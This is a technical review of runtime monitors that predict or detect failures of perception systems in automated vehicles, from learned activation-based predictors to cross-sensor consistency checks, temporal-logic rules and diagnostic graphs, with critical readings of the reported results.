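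The same team's *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020) predicts the mAP over a sliding window of frames instead of one frame at a time. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2023), in *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, argued that raw activations can mislead a monitor. Processing them first reduced the ratio of missed errors by 14% on Berkeley Deep Drive. Keser and Knoll later tested a related method from the same group, which sets the smallest activations to zero. Its AUROC was lower than with raw activations in three of four comparisons and 0.001 higher in the fourth. Keser and Knoll labelled frames by missed objects instead of mAP, which may explain why their results differ.

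For lidar, Yatbaz and colleagues found that the early layers of the backbone were more informative than the last one for predicting detection failures. Lidar points are sparse, and the grid in the early layers is still fine enough for a few points on a distant pedestrian to show up in the features.

### Combining several layers of a camera detector

Keser and Knoll designed *LFA* to avoid choosing a layer. It averages each feature map in the four stages of a ResNet-50 backbone, producing four lists of 256 to 2,048 numbers. It then converts the lists to the same length and combines them with a small transformer network, which predicts whether the detector has missed an object. The transformer uses attention to compute how much weight to give each list in each frame.

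LFA was compared with a monitor trained on the detector's confidence scores and with one trained on only the last layer. In the table, the miss rate is the share of error frames that a monitor fails to flag.

| Dataset and detector | Confidence scores: AUROC, miss rate | Last layer: AUROC, miss rate | LFA: AUROC, miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854, 18% | 0.891, 6% | 0.912, 21% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735, 31% | 0.793, 20% | 0.842, 20% |
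| Berkeley Deep Drive, DETR | 0.798, 42% | 0.774, 33% | 0.805, 13% |
| Berkeley Deep Drive, Faster R-CNN | 0.701, 17% | 0.697, 4% | 0.716, 3% |

LFA has the highest AUROC in every row, but its lead on Berkeley Deep Drive is small, and the paper doesn't report how much the results vary across repeated runs. The miss rates are hard to compare because the paper doesn't report the corresponding false alarm rates. A monitor can reach a 3% miss rate by flagging nearly everything, and LFA probably comes close to doing so in the last row, where its AUROC is only 0.716.

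LFA missed more error frames than the last-layer monitor on KITTI with DETR, perhaps because the two monitors' thresholds fell at different points and LFA raised fewer alarms. This is more likely than Keser and Knoll's suggestion that the detector was so accurate that few frames contained errors, which favoured the last-layer monitor at the chosen threshold. If their F1 score refers to error frames, as is usual, then 96% of the last-layer monitor's alarms were right. With an AUROC of 0.891, that is possible only if at least about 60% of the test frames contained an error.

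On KITTI with Faster R-CNN, the last layer alone gave an AUROC of 0.793, all four layers with equal weight gave 0.820, and LFA gave 0.842. So roughly half of LFA's gain came from having more layers, and the rest came from weighting them by attention. On KITTI, the second layer received half of the total weight, while on Berkeley Deep Drive the third layer received two thirds. A single layer chosen by testing on KITTI would therefore probably have been the wrong one for Berkeley Deep Drive.

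### Adding time to a lidar monitor

A pedestrian walking behind a parked van disappears gradually, so the detector's activations from the last second or two may help predict a miss. Yatbaz and colleagues tested this with *TRIM*, which monitors the lidar detector CenterPoint. TRIM computes the mean, standard deviation, maximum, 5th percentile and 95th percentile of each channel in two backbone layers, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame. A small convolutional network then processes the numbers from the current frame and the three before it, which together span 1.5 seconds.

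Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704 and lowered the false alarm rate at 95% recall from 81.8% to 75.9%. The comparison is fair, since both versions used the same layers, labels and training settings, and the results varied little across training runs with different random starting weights. But the 0.018 gain in AUROC is smaller than the 0.032 difference between the four-frame monitor's AUROC on the validation scenes (0.736) and on the test scenes (0.704).

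Most of the benefit came from the first additional frame. In a version with a third layer, two frames gave an AUROC of 0.694 and eight frames gave 0.697. The third layer, taken from a later part of the network, made the results worse. On its own it reached an AUROC of 0.637, compared with 0.694 for the better of the two backbone layers.

Yatbaz and colleagues also trained the monitor to predict future errors. It reached 0.697 for errors half a second ahead and 0.668 for errors two and a half seconds ahead. An early warning would give a vehicle more time to brake, but these figures may overstate how well the monitor predicts new errors. If the detector is already missing a pedestrian and continues to miss her, a monitor that recognises the current miss will also be right about the later one. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest testing whether a monitor can predict when a miss begins.

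One of their baselines, which is relevant to the debate about novelty, measured how far a frame's activations were from those of the 50 nearest error-free training frames. On frames from the same dataset as the training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.617, which is better than chance but below the single-frame monitor trained on errors.

The monitor's own network is fast enough, taking 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, but its false alarm rate is an obstacle. At 99% recall, every version flagged at least 92% of the error-free frames. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as an additional signal that takes little computation, to be combined with other evidence rather than used alone.

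### Comparing the detector with a foundation model

LFA and TRIM use only the detector's own activations. If the detector's backbone represents a person in an unusual pose much like a bush, the monitor has to detect the error from activations that already contain it. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) adds an outside source of information, the foundation model DINO. A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data for general use, and DINO learned from images without annotations.

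The KGFP monitor checks whether a YOLOv8 detector has missed people in an image. It condenses the detector's activations into 64 numbers, and separately condenses the DINO network's representation of the image into another 64. It then computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training pushes the cosine up for images in which the detector finds everyone and down for images in which it misses someone. The monitor accepts an image if the cosine is above 0.843, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 33 degrees. Two random lists of 64 numbers are nearly always close to a right angle, so the designers expect input that neither network can represent meaningfully to cause an alarm.

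On COCO photographs, the detector found 64.3% of all annotated people. In the images that KGFP accepted, it found 84.5%. KGFP raises this figure only by rejecting images in which the detector misses many people, so the result depends on how many images it rejects, which the paper doesn't report. The stated false alarm rate of 5% covers only images in which the detector found everyone. If half of all images contained a miss and KGFP rejected 70% of those, for example, it would reject about 37% of all images.

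Recall for people is 64.3% over all images and 84.5% on the accepted ones, so the rejected images must contain at least 1 − 64.3/84.5, or 24%, of all annotated people. This minimum assumes that the detector found nobody in the rejected images. If it found a more realistic 40% of the people in them, the share rises to 45%. A car can't skip nearly half of the pedestrians it meets, so the 84.5% recall describes the easier part of the task.

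Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the monitor on unfamiliar kinds of image without changing the threshold. The table shows the percentage of people found in accepted images. The last two columns give results for novelty monitors that use the detector's activations. One is a nearest-neighbour method, and the other, ViM, measures how far the activations depart from the main patterns in the training data.

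| Test images | No monitor | KGFP | Nearest neighbours | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 64.3 | 84.5 | 65.1 | 65.5 |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1 | 71.4 | 68.3 | 67.3 |
| Paintings | 29.7 | 36.2 | 32.8 | 32.3 |
| Handmade figures | 31.5 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| Sketches | 24.9 | 29.5 | 32.7 | 34.1 |
| Cartoons | 13.2 | 19.3 | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Tattoos | 9.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.2 |

The novelty monitors perform best on sketches, and the nearest-neighbour monitor also performs best on handmade figures. KGFP has the best average over the six unfamiliar sets, at 34.2%, but the detector still misses about two thirds of the people in images that the monitor accepted. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% for both familiar and novel images, which its results contradict. In rain, snow and fog, the most relevant conditions for driving, KGFP reduces the share of missed people in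 accepted images from 34% to 29%.

Part of the problem is the fixed threshold. KGFP's average AUROC on the unfamiliar sets is 0.803, well above the nearest-neighbour monitor's 0.689, so it ranks images fairly well. A lower tolerance might have rejected many more of the bad ones. But engineers would need annotated images from the new conditions to set it, and they wouldn't have these when a car drives into its first snowstorm.

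It is also unclear how much DINO contributes. A trained monitor that used only DINO's description reached 69.1% on COCO, so the detector's activations are necessary. But the researchers didn't test a trained monitor that used only the detector's activations, and the novelty monitors that do use them were trained without examples of failures. When the researchers replaced the angle with an ordinary classifier that used both sources, recall fell only to 83.7%, so the angle matters little. DINO also has to process every image alongside the detector. The researchers expect this to add considerable computing time but didn't measure it.

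### Does a monitor need the activations?

All three monitors need access to the detector's internal values. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether such access helps a monitor detect failures. They studied LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from camera images, and VAD, which plans the vehicle's path directly from camera images. For each system, they trained monitors on activations, on data available outside the network, and on both together. The outside data were the predicted lanes for LaneSegNet, and the planned path, the driving command and the vehicle's own motion for VAD. The table shows the AUROC for four kinds of failure.

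| Failure | Activations | Outside data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted lanes more than 0.5 m off on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Planned path more than 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Planned path touches the edge of the road | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Planned path passes within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |

Activations predicted every kind of failure better than chance, but adding them to the outside data never gave a statistically clear improvement. A network computes its output from its activations, so they should contain at least as much information as the output, but a monitor gets only a condensed summary of them and has to learn from limited examples. The output already describes the lanes or the path in a form that a small model can use.

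Advani and colleagues show that a weak comparison could easily have made activations seem necessary. In a test that counted either a large path error or a collision as a failure, the monitor with activations reached an AUROC of 0.844. One that used only the vehicle's motion and the driving command reached 0.753, and one that used only the planned path and the command reached 0.815. Using the motion, planned path and command together raised the AUROC to 0.900, above that of the monitor with activations.

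They also found that a monitor can score well without recognising failures. When failure was defined as a planned direction more than 10 degrees off, the driving command alone predicted it with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance. Monitors for object detectors could have the same problem with crowded scenes. A detector has more chances to miss a pedestrian in a frame with twenty than in a frame with two, so a monitor could score well by flagging busy streets. Comparing its scores only among frames with similar numbers of objects would reveal this.

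None of these tests involved an object detector, and the lane test ignored missed detections, the kind of error that matters most here. It measured only the accuracy of lanes that LaneSegNet had found. In object detection, the closest equivalent to an inaccurate lane is a badly placed box, which a monitor may recognise from the output because it has an odd size or overlaps another box. A missed pedestrian may leave nothing in the output, so activations should be more likely to help detect that error.

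The *TRIM* results seem to support this only weakly. The highest confidence score in each frame did worse than chance, but this baseline was a single number with no training, and treating a high score as the warning instead of a low one would raise its AUROC from 0.436 to 0.564. Keser and Knoll used a stronger baseline, a model trained on the confidence scores. On Berkeley Deep Drive, that model had a slightly higher AUROC than the monitor using the last layer and came within 0.016 of LFA with both detectors. On KITTI, it was clearly behind, by 0.057 with DETR and 0.107 with Faster R-CNN. In Rahman and colleagues' tests on KITTI, however, the count of confident boxes did about as well as the pooled activations.

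These studies use different sensors, detectors and labels, so they aren't conclusive, but they suggest that much of the gap in the TRIM tests reflects a weak baseline. None of the output baselines used everything a detector provides. A monitor could also use the positions, sizes and classes of the boxes, the low-scoring boxes that the detector discards, and tracks from earlier frames. MetaDetect got much of its accuracy from boxes that non-maximum suppression had removed. Advani and colleagues recommend building the strongest such monitor first, then adding activations and comparing the two monitors on the same frames. The papers on LFA, TRIM and KGFP don't include this test.

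### Scarce failures and faulty labels

A better detector gives its monitor fewer mistakes to learn from. The training set for *TRIM* had 22,507 frames, 3,040 of them with an error. If a detector made an error in only one frame in a thousand, researchers would need about 3 million annotated frames to collect that many error frames. The 3,040 frames are also less varied than 3,040 independent examples would be, because the frames are half a second apart. If the detector misses a pedestrian for five seconds, it produces ten nearly identical error frames.

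When errors are rare, researchers can give them more weight in training, as Keser and Knoll do, or show them to the monitor more often, as Yatbaz and colleagues do. Both methods keep the monitor from learning to label every frame correct, but they don't add kinds of failure that are missing from the data. Rahman and colleagues define failures as the worst k% of frames, so there are always some to train on, but if the detector is very good, some of those frames may contain no serious error.

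*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) describes learning to predict a robot's failures directly from images as impractical, because serious failures are too rare. It uses two models instead. The first uses the image to predict perception errors, which are common enough to learn from. The second estimates how likely those errors are to make the robot fail.

Zimmermann and colleagues depart from the usual method by training KGFP on the same 64,115 COCO images that the detector was trained on, which gives them more examples. KGFP still did well on new COCO photographs, with an AUROC of 0.929. But the researchers also set the alarm threshold on some of the training images. If the detector's activations differ on images it was trained on, the false alarm rate on new photographs may not be the intended 5%.

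Missing annotations do more harm than the apparent false alarms that Keser and Knoll found. If annotators and the detector both miss a distant car, the frame counts as correct, and the monitor learns to classify such frames as correct. This is a particular risk because people and detectors probably overlook the same objects, such as small, dark or half-hidden ones. A test with the same annotations would not reveal this error.

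A second sensor can supply the labels instead, as the stereo camera did for Daftry and colleagues. This makes it practical to label large amounts of training data, and the sensor may detect objects that annotators can't see in the image. But stereo cameras work poorly in glare and darkness, so the labels are likely to be least reliable in the same conditions where the monitored camera fails.

### A new city or a new detector

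In tests by Rahman and colleagues, a learned monitor transferred unevenly to new surroundings. When they trained the detector and the monitor on KITTI and ran both on Berkeley Deep Drive, the AUROC stayed above 0.82. In the other direction, it fell to 0.696 with one backbone and 0.587 with the other, even though Berkeley Deep Drive is the more varied dataset.

In the same tests, recall (the share of errors caught) misleadingly made the monitor seem to work better on new datasets. Recall was between 52% and 66% when the training and test images came from the same dataset, and between 79% and 82% when they came from different ones. From Berkeley Deep Drive to KITTI, recall rose while the AUROC fell, which suggests that the monitor flagged more frames of every kind, including correct ones.

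These experiments don't cover replacing the detector. The meaning of each channel in a network depends on its training, so channel 12 may respond to wheels in one version and to shadows in the next. A monitor that reads activations will therefore usually need retraining after every detector update, even if the design stays the same. Retraining requires another set of annotated images that the new detector wasn't trained on, including enough images on which it fails. A monitor that reads boxes and scores gets its input in the same form from every detector, and a carmaker could use one even if the detector's supplier doesn't give access to the internals. It would still need testing, because a new detector can make different mistakes and give different scores to correct boxes.

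## Consistency checks over time and between sensors

A consistency check compares two outputs that should agree, such as the boxes in successive frames or the objects that a camera and a lidar each detect. If the camera detector reports a pedestrian 10 metres ahead and the lidar detector reports nothing there, one of them is wrong, and a monitor can raise an alarm without determining whether the pedestrian exists. Such a check can therefore work without examples of the detector's failures, whereas a learned predictor needs them, and usually needs new ones after every update to the detector.

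The check only works if both sources describe the same place at the same moment. If a lidar scan is 50 milliseconds older than the camera frame, an oncoming car at 20 metres per second has moved a metre in between, and a comparison that ignores this delay would find an error where there is none. A harder problem to fix is that the check misses an error when both sources make the same mistake, because they still agree.

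### Lost tracks and stereo pairs

Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, used two comparisons to find cars that a camera detector had missed. The first compares the detector's output with that of a tracker, which follows a patch of the image from frame to frame and can estimate where a car should be even when the detector outputs no box for it. If no detection overlaps the tracker's box with an IoU of at least 0.5, the method flags a possible miss.

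The second comparison uses a stereo camera, which takes two pictures from slightly different positions. An object appears farther to the right in the left-hand picture, and this shift, the disparity, grows as the object gets closer. The method runs the detector on both pictures and moves each box from the right-hand picture to the right by the median disparity inside it. If a box starts at pixel 400 and the median disparity is 20 pixels, the left-hand picture should have a matching box that starts at pixel 420. If there is no matching box, that is also a possible miss.

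Many of these candidates are false. The tracker may follow the same car twice, disparity is unreliable for small objects, and a car visible to the right camera may be hidden from the left. A false detection in one image also looks like a miss in the other. Ramanagopal and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to pick out the real misses. It uses 11 simple measurements, such as the candidate's position, size and overlap with other boxes, plus the length of the track for the comparison over time.

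They trained three detectors on images from a video game. They then trained the tracker and the random forest on 12 simulated driving sequences and tested the system on 92 others and on real KITTI footage. The table shows the average precision for finding real misses among the candidates. In each pair, the first figure comes from flagging every candidate and the second from the random forest.

| Comparison and test data | SSD | Faster R-CNN | RRC |
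|---|---|---|---|
| Over time, game | 0.44 / 0.77 | 0.50 / 0.85 | 0.67 / 0.86 |
| Over time, KITTI | 0.65 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.94 |
| Stereo, game | 0.47 / 0.77 | 0.50 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.93 |
| Stereo, KITTI | 0.59 / 0.77 | 0.54 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.88 |

Inconsistencies were the most reliable sign of a miss for RRC, the most accurate of the three detectors. On KITTI, about 87% of its unmatched tracks were real misses, even without the random forest. Working well with an accurate detector is an advantage over learned predictors, which get harder to train as the detector improves.

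The two comparisons mostly find different errors. With RRC on KITTI, the comparison over time flagged 1,335 misses and the stereo comparison flagged 1,509, but only 493 appeared in both sets. Together they flagged 2,351, which is 56% more than stereo alone.

The average precision of 0.94 covers only the candidates, so it doesn't mean that the method finds 94% of missed cars. A car can become a candidate only if the detector finds it in an earlier frame or in the other picture. As Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge, the method can't find a car that the detector never detects. Adding the flagged cars to the detector's output raised the F1 score on KITTI from 84.0% to 87.5% for RRC and from 80.2% to 81.0% for Faster R-CNN, so most of the detectors' errors remained.

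The comparison over time can also come too late. Ramanagopal and colleagues give the example of a car pulling out of a driveway that the detector first finds ten frames late, when a collision may already have happened. Until then, there is no track to compare with. The stereo comparison could help sooner if the detector finds the car in one of the two pictures, but it requires running the detector twice. The 5 milliseconds per frame that the researchers report covers only the measurements and the random forest.

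### Rules in a few lines of code

Developers often know what kinds of mistakes their detector makes. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, let them turn this knowledge into short functions called model assertions. An assertion takes the detector's recent inputs and outputs and returns zero if it finds nothing wrong, or a higher number for a more serious suspected error. Each one took fewer than 60 lines of code. The researchers checked 50 random alarms from each rule by hand:

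| Rule | Raises an alarm when | Alarms that were detector errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | An object vanishes and soon returns | 96% |
| Appear | An object is present only briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | A lidar box has no overlapping camera box | 98% |

The remaining flicker and appear alarms came from mistakes in linking boxes between frames, not from the detector. Even if 50 out of 50 alarms are correct, the true rate of correct alarms could still be about 93%. More importantly, the researchers didn't count the errors that triggered no alarm, so these figures don't measure the monitor's recall.

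The rules caught errors that a confidence threshold would miss. In street-camera video, the errors with the highest confidence scores were around the 94th percentile of all boxes. A rule about overlap can flag a duplicate box whatever its score.

A comparison between sensors can also miss objects if it runs in only one direction. The example code for the agree rule goes through the lidar boxes and looks for a camera box that overlaps each one. If only the camera finds a pedestrian, the code raises no alarm, so developers need a second loop that starts from the camera boxes. *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* (Keser, 2023) notes that any checker that runs only when the detector outputs something has a similar limit, because it can find false detections but not missed objects.

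The flicker rule raises its alarm too late for a moving vehicle, which needs the warning while the object is still missing. The rule allows a single change, so it doesn't flag a tracked car when it vanishes. It flags the car only if it returns within the set time, because two changes so close together are implausible. The rule still works well for finding training data. Kang and colleagues filled such gaps with boxes inferred from nearby frames, and retraining on the result raised the detector's mAP on the street video from 34.4 to 49.9 without human annotation. The rule also needs frequent frames, so they didn't use it on nuScenes, where the two samples per second were too far apart.

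### A rule for vanishing pedestrians

Engineers can write rules more precisely in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators for time, and use software to check them. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a common choice for numbers that change over time, such as speed and distance. But *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) points out that STL can't directly express requirements on the perception system itself. A detector outputs a list of objects whose length changes, and a rule about one pedestrian has to track her from one list to the next.

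Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL) fills this gap. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) quotes a TQTL rule that if an object is a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, it must remain a cyclist with a probability above 0.6 for the next five frames. A similar rule for vehicles might have flagged the repeated changes of class before the Tempe crash. Spatio-temporal perception logic (STPL), which the 2022 paper introduces, adds spatial terms, for example to specify how often boxes should overlap. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that checks TQTL rules and their spatial extensions at run time, and connects it to the driving simulator CARLA and to ROS, a software framework for robots.

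As a simple example, take the rule that a tracked pedestrian inside the camera's field of view may not vanish for more than three frames. In symbols, every tracked pedestrian p must satisfy

G F[0,3] (detected(p) ∨ ¬inview(p))

G means "in every frame", F[0,3] means "in this frame or one of the next three", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The formula therefore requires that in at least one of any four consecutive frames, the detector finds the pedestrian or she is outside the field of view. The tracker estimates where she is when there is no box.

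The table applies the rule to four invented pedestrians over ten frames. A filled circle means the detector found the pedestrian, and an empty one means it didn't.

| Pedestrian | Frames 1 to 10 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| In plain view, missed in frames 4 to 8 | ● ● ● ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ● ● | Frame 7, correct |
| Behind a parked van in frames 4 to 8 | ● ● ● ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ● ● | Frame 7, false |
| In plain view, detected on and off | ● ● ○ ○ ○ ● ○ ○ ○ ● | None |
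| In plain view, never detected | ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ | None |

For the first pedestrian, frame 7 is the fourth miss in a row. At ten frames a second, the alarm comes 0.3 seconds after the first miss. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres. The tracker in Salvi and colleagues' example drops an object only after nine misses, so the alarm would come while the track still exists.

The second pedestrian has the same sequence of detections, but the van hides her, so the detector correctly outputs no box. Engineers could prevent this false alarm by changing the condition to "detected, outside the field of view or hidden". The monitor would then need an estimate of what is hidden, perhaps based on the van's box and distance. If the detector missed a visible pedestrian and reported a nonexistent van in front of her, the monitor would wrongly suppress the alarm. The original alarm may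 also be worth keeping because a pedestrian who walks behind a van may step out in front of the car.

The detector misses the third pedestrian in six frames out of ten without breaking the rule. Another rule could limit the total number of misses per second. The fourth pedestrian has no track, so neither rule applies to her.

A monitor needs to allow short gaps in detection to avoid constant alarms. If a detector misses a visible pedestrian in 10% of frames, a monitor that reacts to every miss raises an alarm about once a second at ten frames a second. If the misses are independent, a monitor that reacts only to runs of four or more raises one about every 18 minutes per pedestrian. Misses with a shared cause, which matter most, would trigger alarms more often.

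Rules about boxes also require someone to define the relevant objects in advance. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, instead write rules about embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from sensor data. They found strong agreement with the ground truth in several robot manipulation tasks. Using embeddings avoids a separate step that turns images into objects and distances, but the rule then depends on whether the embedding reflects the change that matters.

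### Testing a formal monitor in simulation

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor called FAME on a YOLOv4 camera detector in the CARLA simulator. The monitor checked that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead kept a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. Yang and Wang wrote this rule in signal temporal logic (STL), representing each pedestrian by signals such as distance and confidence. A tool generated the monitor's code from the rule, and the monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's processor time.

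The researchers ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed to meet the requirement in 31 of the difficult runs, and FAME flagged 29 of them (93.5%). In one run, low sun saturated the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the detector missed a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. FAME raised an alarm because an object it had been following vanished without leaving the area.

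The 93.5% comes from only 31 failures, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang also defined failure as breaking the same requirement that the monitor checks. The test therefore shows that the monitor usually detects violations of that requirement, but it doesn't show what share of all dangerous errors the requirement covers.

Some of the violations may not have been dangerous. In another run, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames, but the detector never lost the pedestrian. Three low-confidence frames break the 90% requirement only if the monitor's window is shorter than 30 frames.

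FAME raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs, which puts the upper limit on its false alarm rate at 3.6% of runs, at 95% confidence. If each run lasted one minute, that limit would mean one false alarm every 28 minutes on average. Yang and Wang give no false alarm rate for the 69 difficult runs in which the detector met the requirement. False alarms would be more likely in those runs, because confidence is more likely to be near the threshold.

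In the two failures that FAME missed, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The researchers propose a new rule that a true pedestrian may never be classified as a statue. But a vehicle can't check this rule, because it has no ground truth for who is a pedestrian. It could check that an object tracked as a pedestrian isn't later classified as a statue, or compare the detector's class with one from another sensor. Cheng and colleagues warn that formal specifications are usually incomplete, even when the notation is precise.

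### Working out which sensor is wrong

When two sensors disagree, a monitor can't identify which one is wrong from that comparison alone. With a third sensor, it can use the pattern of disagreements to help identify the faulty one. Antonante and colleagues represent these comparisons with a diagnostic graph. In its simplest form, each module, such as the camera detector, is a node, and each test links the modules it compares. The full version has a node for each way a module or its output can fail.

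Suppose a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, each with its own detector, and a monitor compares the outputs of every pair of detectors. Each test passes if the two detectors agree and fails otherwise.

| What is wrong | Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Camera only | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Lidar only | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Radar only | Pass | Fail | Fail |
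| Lidar and radar, in the same way | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| All three, in the same way | Pass | Pass | Pass |

If only one of the three sensors is wrong, it is the one that disagrees with the other two. But a faulty camera produces the same pattern of disagreement as a lidar and radar that make the same mistake. If the camera reports a pedestrian and the other two report an empty road, either the camera has detected someone who isn't there, or the lidar and radar have both missed a real person. A majority vote would accept the lidar and radar readings, and if those are wrong, the car ignores the only sensor that detected the pedestrian.

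How likely the majority is to be right depends on whether the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose the camera is wrong in 4% of frames, the lidar in 3% and the radar in 5%. If the errors are independent, only the camera is wrong in about 3.7% of frames, and only the lidar and radar are wrong in about 0.14%. A faulty camera is then about 26 times as likely as a joint lidar and radar fault. If a shared cause makes the lidar and radar fail in the same way in 2% of frames, with the same overall error rates, a faulty camera is only about twice as likely. The test results are the same whether the errors are independent or share a cause.

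The two failed tests are reason enough for a vehicle to slow down, even if it doesn't know which sensor is at fault. Identifying the faulty sensor matters when the vehicle has to choose which output to follow, or when engineers want to know what to fix.

Antonante and colleagues call a system κ-diagnosable if a monitor can always correctly identify the faults when there are at most κ of them. The three-sensor system is 1-diagnosable. In general, if each test compares two modules and may pass when both are wrong, identifying κ faults requires at least 2κ + 1 modules, so two faults require at least five. With four modules, two could agree with each other and contradict the other two, which also agree, and without a majority the monitor could not tell which pair was faulty.

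This guarantee depends on what a test result means. Antonante and colleagues distinguish three models:

| Model | A failed test means | A passed test means |
|---|---|---|
| OR | At least one module is wrong | Neither is wrong |
| Weak-OR | At least one module is wrong | Neither is wrong, or both are |
| Weaker-OR | At least one module is wrong | Nothing |

Their larger system for finding obstacles is 5-diagnosable under the first model, 3-diagnosable under the second and 0-diagnosable under the third. The guarantee disappears if a test can pass when only one module is wrong, which might happen when the lidar and camera boxes are too far apart for safety but still within the test's tolerance.

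### Three ways to read the pattern

The deterministic algorithm looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests. If the camera–lidar and camera–radar tests fail, the cause could be a faulty camera, or faults in both the lidar and the radar. The algorithm chooses the camera because that explanation needs only one fault. It uses the Weaker-OR model, so it ignores tests that pass, and its answer is not guaranteed to be correct.

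The probabilistic algorithm uses a factor graph, which combines how common each fault is with how reliable each test is, and looks for the most likely set of faults. One way to model a test is called Noisy-OR:

P(pass) = product over modules of (1 − d) if the module is wrong, or (1 − a) if it is right

Here d is the probability that the test catches a module's fault, and a is the probability that the module causes a false alarm. With d at 0.9 and a at 0.02 for both modules, the test passes 96% of the time when both are right, 9.8% when one is wrong and 1% when both are wrong. The formula's assumption fails when two sensors miss the same pedestrian. The test is then almost certain to pass, although the formula makes a pass less likely with two faults than with one.

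The third approach trains a graph neural network on examples with known faults. Each node repeatedly combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours, and the network predicts which faults are present. Like the factor graph, it needs annotated data, so a monitor that uses it loses part of the advantage of a consistency check.

Antonante and colleagues tested all three on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the LGSVL simulator. They monitored four modules: the camera, lidar and radar detectors, and the sensor fusion that combines their results. For each of the six pairs of modules, separate tests compared the number of obstacles, their positions (to within 2.5 metres) and their classes. They ran ten scenarios, including an overturned lorry and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck, at different times of day and in rain and fog.

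The monitor ran every 0.3 seconds and checked for 16 possible faults, 12 in the outputs and four in the modules. The researchers also tried two simple baselines. One marks every module in a failed test as faulty, and the other marks the sensor that engineers rank as less reliable. The last column shows how often each method was right about whether any output was faulty.

| Method | All 16 faults | 12 output faults | Any output fault |
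|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 88.5% |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 96.5% | 89.1% |
| Smallest explanation | 91.1% | 93.7% | 89.1% |
| Blame the less reliable sensor | 92.4% | 94.7% | 89.1% |
| Blame every module in a failed test | 84.9% | 89.1% | 89.1% |

The factor graph was best at identifying faults, with an accuracy of 93.3% over all 16, but this was less than one percentage point better than a fixed ranking of sensors. At that accuracy, it misjudged about one of the 16 faults each time it ran. Accuracy also overstates its performance, because most of the faults are absent most of the time. Its precision was 85% and its recall was 67%, so it missed a third of the faults that were present.

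The simplest method was as good as any other at detecting that something had gone wrong. The factor graph scored 88.5% and the others 89.1%, a difference of one sample in a test set of 165. The elaborate algorithms are useful only for identifying what went wrong.

The researchers also derived a limit on how many mistakes to expect in future. With N possible faults and n independent test samples, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

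expected mistakes ≤ average mistakes in the test + N × √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n)

With 16 faults, 165 samples and a δ of 0.05, the last term adds about 1.7 mistakes per sample, which makes the limit too loose to be much help here. Samples taken 0.3 seconds apart in the same drive also aren't independent. The training and test samples came from the same ten scenarios, so results in new situations could be worse.

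### When the sensors agree on a mistake

Antonante and colleagues did try one new scenario, in which a deer crosses the road. The radar detected the deer but the camera detector didn't, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.4 metres per second and needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms.

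But the alarm stopped partway through the approach, when the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar detector missed it as well, so the camera and lidar outputs both showed a clear road. The alarm returned only when the deer re-entered the radar's view. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the monitor should have treated the deer as still present, since objects rarely vanish. This would combine the comparison between sensors with the kind of rule that applies to a vanishing pedestrian.

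Shared training data could explain a miss like this one. A camera and a lidar work on different physical principles, but both detectors are neural networks, and if neither has learned to recognise animals, both can overlook a deer in plain view. The problem is worse for a stereo pair, where the same network processes both pictures. Fog can also affect both sensors, because it scatters laser light and blurs the camera image. A parked lorry can hide a child from every sensor on the roof.

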